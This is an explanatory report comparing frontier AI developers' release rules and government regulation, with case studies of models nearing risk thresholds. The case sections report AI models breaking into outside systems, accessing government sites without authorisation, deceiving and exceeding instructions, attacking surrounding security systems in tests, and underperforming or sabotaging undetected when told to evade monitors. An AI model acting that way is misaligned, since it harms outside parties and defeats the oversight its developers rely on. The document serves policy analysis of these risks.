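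In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but the new document covers more risks. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in the older document. It also brings back manipulation, as influence operations and election interference, and adds loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model.

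Under the plainest release rule it has written, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down. When the company accepts a risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. Recording those conditions could be valuable because it gives a later reviewer something definite to check.

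OpenAI has dealt with the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic by treating a model as though it had crossed a threshold whenever it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. This is a sensible way to apply a veto when measurements are poor, and it errs towards safeguards. It doesn't help with the other half of the test, because "acceptable", like "sufficiently", has no numerical definition. For manipulation, OpenAI has not yet settled on levels of risk. It believes that monitoring after release works better there than testing beforehand, so the rule can hardly block a release on those grounds.

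### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's original one, and the September 2025 version also works as a conditional veto. When a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews a safety case (a structured argument that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level) before releasing the model externally. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

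Meta's version 1.1, from February 2025 and since replaced, had stricter wording. Under it, Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold and would not release one that reached the high threshold, although Meta also counted benefits in its wider assessment. Zuckerberg has promised Meta's independent directors a role that would involve them earlier than Anthropic's board, which in most cases receives the decision after the chief executive has made it.

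## What governments and regulators have chosen

Most governments have asked AI developers to set, publish and keep to their own risk limits, rather than setting limits for them. The main exceptions are the European Union's bans on certain uses of AI and a New York ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk", which the state removed before finalising the law.

| Instrument | Kind of rule | Who sets the limit | Legal force |
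|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Duty to write and publish a conditional veto | The developer | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Veto on listed practices | Legislators | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Conditional veto | The developer | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the Act |
| US government report on open weights (2024) | Weighing test | No one | Advice to the White House |
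| California's SB 53 | Duty to publish a rule and follow it | The developer | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | Ban on "unreasonable risk", in effect a weighing test | The courts | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Duty to publish a rule and follow it | The developer | Binding from January 2027 |
| Manchester Compact | Principles, with no release rule so far | No one yet | Proposal |

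### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.AI, among the 16. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

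The text prescribes the form of the rule but lets each company set the limit. Each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it. It must explain how it chose them and give examples of situations that would cross them. It may continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk that low.

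The commitments therefore require companies to write a conditional red-line veto that does not take benefits into account. A company can define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting where the model will be used, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" a risk but does not define that phrase, so its requirement barely meets this condition.

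A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty beyond criticism, and it may also be free to change them. The opening paragraph allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve as long as they publicly explain why. That range includes the promise not to deploy, which is in paragraph IV. Anthropic has had no general limit on risk since February 2026, but it published its reasons, so it could cite the opening paragraph. A critic could reply that a company without a limit is no longer doing what paragraph IV describes. The text supports both readings and doesn't name anyone to decide between them.

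Governments could have settled the matter by setting the thresholds themselves. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two and a half years later, Britain is still preparing international standards for discussion.

### Flat bans in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the nearest thing to an absolute veto in AI law. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans a list of practices. For example, a company may not scrape facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build a recognition database, or sell a system that manipulates people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It cannot defend a banned practice by showing that the benefits outweigh the harms. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover,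 whichever is higher.

Even here, legislators left some room for weighing. The Act generally forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Before relying on an exception, the police must consider how serious and likely the harm would be if they did not use the system, and how its use would affect people's rights. The rule therefore combines a fixed limit on purposes with case-by-case weighing.

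These bans apply to particular systems and uses, so they rarely determine whether a developer can release a general-purpose model. An employer that uses a chatbot to read its employees' emotions may break the law, but the developer doesn't have to withhold the chatbot from everyone else. None of the bans adopted in 2024 covers help with making biological weapons.

### How a signatory to the EU Code decides

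The EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that come from the models' advanced capabilities. It doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to comply. Alexander Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial copy by one of the Code's vice-chairs, states that the drafters expected the Safety and Security chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission will focus on checking whether companies that sign the Code follow it.

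Under the chapter, a signatory has to:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Set measurable tiers for each of these, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level.
3. Estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and add a safety margin.
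4. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
5. Go ahead only if they are. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. The margin has to allow for possible improvements to the model after the assessment, abilities the tests may have missed, and the possibility that users defeat the safeguards.

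If mᵢ is the margin for risk i, the company may go ahead only if

Rᵢ + mᵢ ≤ Tᵢ for every i,

and only if the overall risk is acceptable too. Consider Model X with hosted access, where the risks are 4 for biology, 20 for cyberattacks and 15 for fraud, against limits of 5, 25 and 20. Without a margin, it passes. If the company thinks it may have underestimated the biology risk by 1.5 units, the figure becomes 5.5 and the model fails.

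Unlike a simple red-line veto, the overall test can block a model that passes every separate limit. Model X's three risks add up to 39, so an overall limit of 35 would block it even without margins. In practice, the overall judgment may be much looser than a sum, because the Code allows verbal ratings such as "moderate", which a company cannot add together.

The acceptance test doesn't mention benefits, and a company doesn't have to include them among the reasons for going ahead that it gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. But a company can consider benefits earlier, when it chooses its own tiers. Nothing in the chapter prevents it from tolerating more risk where a capability is especially useful, as long as it can justify the result as acceptable. Benefits can also affect the choice of safeguards, since the Code encourages developers to reduce biological risk "without unduly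 reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

This is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend, except that they would prefer a regulator to set the limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies choose their own risk tolerance but says it is critical that they set it in advance.

The Code only partly ensures this. A company can confirm its first framework as late as two weeks before the model goes on the market. It can also revise the framework later if it records how and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days. It could therefore loosen a tier shortly before a launch, although the regulator would see the change.

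Independent experts must test the model unless it is similar to one that has already passed, or the company has searched for qualified testers and found none. Companies do not need the regulator's approval to release a model, but they must submit their report by the time it goes on the market. They can sometimes submit the full version up to 15 business days later.

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power works much better for hosted models than for open-weight models.

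### The US report on open weights

In the United States, the clearest official attempt to weigh marginal risks and benefits came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy. It studied powerful models with widely available weights on President Biden's orders. In its July 2024 report, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government watch for emerging risks but not restrict the open-weight models then available. It argued that these models make AI tools more accessible to small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals.

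NTIA asked what risks and benefits open weights add beyond those of closed models and other existing technology, but it did not calculate a total. It said that even with perfect forecasts of what models could do, "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov, *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024). NTIA proposed collecting better evidence and preparing responses to different levels of risk, which left later restrictions possible.

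When neither the risks nor the benefits of a release can be measured, the default determines the outcome. NTIA's default was to allow publication until there was enough evidence for a restriction. The EU Code instead invokes the precautionary principle and requires a safety margin when evidence is poor. Suppose an open-weight model's biology risk could be anywhere from 2 to 12, and the limit is 5. A signatory to the Code that allowed for the full uncertainty would withhold the weights, while a government following NTIA's approach would let the developer publish them and would monitor the effects.

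NTIA's default was easier to defend for the models of 2024 than for today's. The agency limited its recommendation to the systems available at the time and acknowledged having "relatively little insight" into future ones. Its conclusion is therefore weak evidence that publishing a much more capable model in 2026 would be safe.

Federal policy has since moved further from restrictions. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open-weight models and let developers choose between open and closed release. In November 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that Trump had so far encouraged companies to police themselves, though he had said he was open to more guardrails. Congress had not regulated AI either, but Democrats had just won control of it and were calling for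 rules.

### California and New York

State legislatures have done more. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards and decide whether to deploy a model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

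SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but doesn't set a level of risk that blocks release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company must therefore apply whichever test it publishes, whether a veto or a balancing test. Anthropic and OpenAI can both comply even though their policies might lead them to opposite decisions about Model X. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

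New York initially went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December. She had negotiated changes with its sponsors, but the text she signed did not yet include them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. That text still required developers to have safeguards against unreasonable risk in place before deployment, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

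The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed both the restriction on deployment and a requirement for annual independent audits, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law is now close to California's. Developers must publish safety plans and transparency reports, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that they must still report safety incidents within 72 hours.

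The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could tighten the reporting duties, but legislators would probably have to vote again to restore the ban.

California's legislature passed a similar ban in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

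### Why "unreasonable risk" is a weighing test

Negligence law judges whether a risk is unreasonable by making a comparison, even though a ban on unreasonable risk sounds like a red line. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on injuries, treats a risk as unreasonable if it outweighs the usefulness of the act that creates it.

Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose and sunk in New York Harbor, and the court had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. Under the Hand formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if

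B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $50 million a year, and a filter would prevent 90% of it, or $45 million. A developer that leaves the filter out is negligent if the filter costs $20 million a year, but not if it costs $60 million. The British test described earlier would probably require the filter even at $60 million, because a cost one-third higher than the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

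Withholding the model is also a precaution, and its burden is the benefit that people lose. If the model provides $1 billion of benefit a year, the formula does not require the developer to give that up to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. The result changes with the probability and the benefit:

| Yearly benefit of release | Yearly chance of a $50 billion attack | Expected loss | Is release unreasonable? |
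|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | $50 million | No |
| $1 billion | 2% | $1 billion | Break-even |
| $1 billion | 5% | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| $10 billion | 5% | $2.5 billion | No |

The last two rows have the same risk, and only the benefit makes the second release reasonable. This is net balancing, so the formula would also permit publishing Model X's weights.

Courts don't have to apply the formula so mechanically. Juries usually don't calculate anything when they decide what a reasonable person would have done, and many would find a 5% yearly chance of a devastating attack unreasonable however valuable the model was. A New York court might also have given the phrase a stricter meaning in a law about catastrophes. But a developer could have argued that its model's benefits justified the risk.

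Even with the ban removed, people injured by a model can still sue for negligence, but generally only after the harm has happened. The original RAISE Act would have let the state act earlier.

### New attempts to set a limit

In late 2026 the British government and several American nonprofits each tried to establish firmer limits. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to "draw a line in the sand" and agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

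- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Burnham's language suggests a red line, but none of the guardrails sets a limit or provides for blocking a model that crosses it. The first guardrail could become a veto if negotiators agreed that no one may release a system that its developer cannot reliably shut down. The second resembles the duties in California and New York, and the third would add the independent checks that New York dropped. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish more detailed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international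 agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

The nonprofits want a court to act immediately. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked for an order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson reports. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

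- AI systems that recursively improve themselves
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control

An order against all five would be a far stricter veto than any government has adopted, but the law behind the suit leaves room for balancing. The plaintiffs rely on California's ban on unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. In nuisance cases, California courts generally ask whether the gravity of the harm outweighs the social usefulness of the conduct. The companies could present evidence of medical and scientific benefits, and a judge might have to weigh those benefits before deciding whether to order a ban.

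The complaint also cites statements by the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". That would be a very high probability in the Hand formula, but it applies to the future of AI as a whole, so the plaintiffs would still have to show how much of the danger comes from each company's next model.

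### How far anyone has enforced these rules

Regulators and courts have barely tested the new rules. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' allegations by 13 November. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes two other attempts to restrict development. Florida, which had sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The request was still pending in mid-November. In October, eight states sought an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values. This order would be a conditional veto, because OpenAI could resume the work by meeting the condition.

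After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. No court had ordered the pause, and the timing alone does not prove the lawsuit caused it.

The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. The European AI Office has requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny summarises. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to those incidents.

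## What happened when models came close to a limit

With so little enforcement, the best evidence of how limits work comes from developers' own decisions. Since May 2025, written limits have led to stronger safeguards, extra tests and one delay of several weeks, but in the cases below they never permanently kept a model from the public. The two most restrictive decisions concerned Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, and in both cases the developer gave a reason other than a newly crossed threshold.

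| Case | What the written limit did | Which rule the decision fits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Required stronger safeguards | Conditional veto |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Prompted worst-case tests, which the model passed | Veto |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Nothing, because the policy had no cyber threshold | Weighing or an unwritten veto |
| Muse Spark, April 2026 | Required safeguards, and may have kept the model hosted | Conditional veto, as far as the record shows |
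| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Delayed the release and restricted some abilities | Conditional veto |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Unclear | Either |
| Anthropic's research threshold, November 2026 | Added duties but blocked nothing | Weighing |

### Claude Opus 4

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, its policy required the ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had shown that its earlier models were below this threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it said that it could not show this for Opus 4, but had not established that the model was above the threshold either.

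Claude Opus 4's system card, a safety report published with a new model, describes a small trial in which participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 raised the score to 42%, and Anthropic released it on the same day without Opus 4's stronger safeguards.

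Opus 4's 38-point rise would have exceeded the 25-point limit in the Berkeley thresholds, which also covers attack plans scored by experts, but Sonnet 4's 17-point rise would not have. Anthropic's own rule required only that the safeguards match the danger, so the company released Opus 4 with filters for questions about weapons and tighter security around the weights.

This was a conditional veto that worked as written. Because of the limit, Anthropic changed the protections around the model, and it did not have to argue that the model's usefulness justified the risk. But the safeguards were ready in time, so the case does not show whether Anthropic would have held back a finished model if they had not been.

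### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem two months later, because it planned to publish a model's weights. In July 2025, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the launch indefinitely for more safety tests, after the company had already moved it once. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

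Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI could release a High-capability model that had adequate safeguards. It did so in July with ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system that it rated High for biological risk (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025). Safeguards would not hold for an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, so it had to stay below High even after someone had deliberately trained it to be dangerous.

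OpenAI therefore did that training itself. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*:

1. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them while it could browse the web.
2. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in which it could write and run code.
3. They compared the results with those of other open-weight models and of OpenAI's hosted models.

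The fine-tuned model performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below High in both areas. At most, it slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned version had not reached High, and the company published the weights on 5 August 2025.

OpenAI thus had two arguments for release. The first, a comparison with o3, addressed whether gpt-oss had crossed the limit, and it was enough to permit release under a veto. The second, a comparison with other open-weight models, was about marginal risk. It would have mattered more if gpt-oss had crossed the limit, since OpenAI might then have argued that publication added little to an existing danger. Because the first argument succeeded, the case does not show whether OpenAI would have accepted the second by itself.

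OpenAI's test was a serious attempt to find a reason not to publish the weights, and publishing them after a bad result would have been hard to reconcile with the framework. But the test measured only the worst OpenAI could do with the training methods and tools of mid-2025, and anyone who kept a copy of the weights can try again as methods and tools improve.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the same ability, and wanted companies and the maintainers of important software to fix their systems first.

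No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this decision, because the company had removed cyber operations from the policy two months earlier. The decision was more restrictive than the one the thresholds had led to for Opus 4, but the thresholds had no visible effect on it.

The decision seems to have been based on the risks and benefits of each form of release. Public access would have helped the most defenders but also attackers, while withholding the model completely would have left the flaws in place. Limiting access to selected users kept much of the benefit, as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show, and gave defenders a head start.

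Yet a developer with an unwritten rule against giving the public such a powerful hacking tool would have made the same choice. Balancing and a veto would lead to different decisions only if public release offered a much larger benefit at the same risk, because a balancer might then accept the risk and a supporter of a veto would not. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of the benefits or the risks.

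The case supports net balancing in one respect, because the most urgent danger was missing from the list of thresholds and Anthropic recognized it through general judgment. But outsiders had no rule to check that judgment against. Anthropic could have released an equally capable model to everyone a month later without breaching a cyber limit.

### Muse Spark and the promised weights

Meta released Muse Spark in the same month, under a new framework that covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) states that the same standards apply to open, hosted and restricted models. Meta tests a model before and after applying safeguards, and deploys it only if it meets the framework's standards.

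Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards was likely to be high-risk in chemistry and biology. It then found the safeguards strong in every risk category it measured, and concluded that the model lacked the autonomy to pose a serious risk of loss of control. Meta released Muse Spark as a hosted model.

Meta presents this as a conditional veto based on residual risk. But the chemical and biological finding may not be why Meta kept the weights private, because Meta could have made the same choice for commercial reasons. Nolan reports that Meta had already been mixing open and proprietary releases for about a year, and rivals were earning more by selling access to hosted models.

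Publishing the weights of a later version would test the limit much better. On 10 August 2026 Meta promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the release would come "in the next few weeks". It is unclear whether Meta has released the weights, and the promise alone does not show how the company would apply its framework to the release.

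Nolan reports two reasons for the plan. Zuckerberg is concerned about concentrated power, and he wants American open models to be the best in the world. These may be good reasons to publish, but they do not address the finding about chemistry and biology.

Meta's safeguards for Muse Spark included filtered training data, safety training and guardrails in its products. Only the filtered data would offer lasting protection after the model was published. To apply a veto consistently, Meta would have to show that Muse Spark 1.2 stays below the limit after a determined attempt to misuse it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If Meta published a model above the limit because of the benefits of open competition, it would be using net balancing.

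### What OpenAI paused before releasing Astra

OpenAI's Astra came closest to testing what a developer does when a model reaches the highest level in its policy. The company's models had improved quickly at hacking. According to Axios, GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, it had to consider whether Astra was Critical.

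In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" a critical rating for the cyber capabilities of its Astra model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

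The slowdown had another cause besides the Critical threshold. OpenAI had recently been testing a different unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when the model's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The test ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products. Astra was not involved, but the incident showed that a model with strong hacking skills could cause harm before its release.

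OpenAI gave more details on 18 August and updated them on 1 September. Several of the pauses involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

| Work affected | Main reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | Resumed after two weeks under stricter controls |
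| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Need for stronger evidence of alignment and secure training | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Possible Critical rating | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Stricter training requirements | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI said that securing its research had caused considerable delays, and it estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system detected a probable breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

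OpenAI's framework required it to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether it complied is debatable, because it continued some work on Astra throughout August. OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards on the day it announced the possible rating, and that only compliant work continued. A stricter reader could object that it was still designing some of those safeguards weeks later. Either way, the limit affected internal work as well as the launch date, and it stopped some work that a rule on public release would not have covered.

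### How Astra reached the public

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats that score cautiously because the model may have seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered.

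OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. These results are stronger evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have remembered flaws that nobody had found.

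OpenAI then had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient against both malicious users and the model acting on its own. It judged that they were, on mixed evidence:

- **Malicious users:** In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and account monitoring as further protection.
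- **Unauthorised actions:** OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, however, Astra still received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.
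- **Monitoring:** Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When OpenAI told it to evade them, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

The monitoring result matters for any rule that relies on capability tests, because a model that can hide its abilities could appear below a threshold. OpenAI had no limit that this result would breach. The Berkeley thresholds include a limit for models that can substantially and persistently deceive their evaluators, though Astra evaded the monitors only after being told to. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a statement to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model would be reliable in other settings.

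OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) with the release on 3 September, just under four weeks after the first warning. A limited group of organisations got access first. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access to all paying ChatGPT users and outside developers in the following days. It gave the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders later.

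Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos. Anthropic restricted access to the whole model, while OpenAI planned a broad release and restricted the most dangerous abilities.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would prevent defenders from doing some legitimate work on fixing software flaws. The safeguards could also interrupt users whose work had nothing to do with security. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks at launch but planned to reduce them later by adjusting the safeguards.

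Astra's case fits a conditional veto better than net balancing. The limit delayed the release and changed its form, and OpenAI's stated test was whether the safeguards were sufficient, regardless of how useful the model was. But if Astra had refused only 85% of the harmful requests, an outsider could not have told whether the framework still allowed its release.

The same system card shows a limit that had no visible effect. OpenAI tested whether Astra was also approaching the Critical level in biology, using tasks that stand in for the design of dangerous organisms:

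| Task | Astra's best score | Provisional Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which variants of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict how a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

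Astra scored below the Critical level on all four tasks. Its score on the first was almost identical to its predecessor's, even though its hacking skills had improved sharply. A veto with separate limits accounts for this difference by requiring the strongest safeguards only in the domain where the model is most dangerous.

### The Astra model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

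OpenAI had planned to release Astra 6.1 in October but scrapped it. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the new version "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that it had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

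The stated reasons fit either a red-line veto or net balancing. A "bar" suggests a minimum standard that a model must meet however useful it is. But *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Under a veto, the benefit of persistence would be irrelevant.

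OpenAI's framework doesn't clearly settle the question. Deception is not one of its three tracked areas, so GPT-6.1 Astra had no separate deception threshold to cross. The framework could still have blocked release indirectly. OpenAI had decided that safeguards for a model with Critical cyber abilities must cover the model's own unauthorised actions, and a model more likely to exceed its instructions might have failed that requirement.

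Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be responsible for making it. The objection is strong under both red-line vetoes and net balancing, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the bar and decided whether the model met it. If it had reached the opposite conclusion, no one outside the company could have shown that it was wrong.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to the public on 17 November, seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models have Critical cyber capabilities and High biological and chemical capabilities.

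In August, OpenAI paused work and warned the public because a model might be rated Critical. By November, even its everyday model had that rating. This is consistent with a conditional veto, but it also means that crossing the highest threshold is no longer a good guide to whether OpenAI will release a model, because the decision depends almost entirely on how it judges the safeguards.

GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the High level for AI self-improvement, which does not restrict release under the 2025 framework.

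### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic had reached a similar threshold a week earlier. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to some of the company's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research.

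Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at the point where AI doubles the rate of progress, whether the company has observed the doubling or expects it. METR's estimate is close to that level but does not show that Anthropic had passed it, because progress on well-specified tasks is only part of AI progress and AI accounted for most but not all of the increase.

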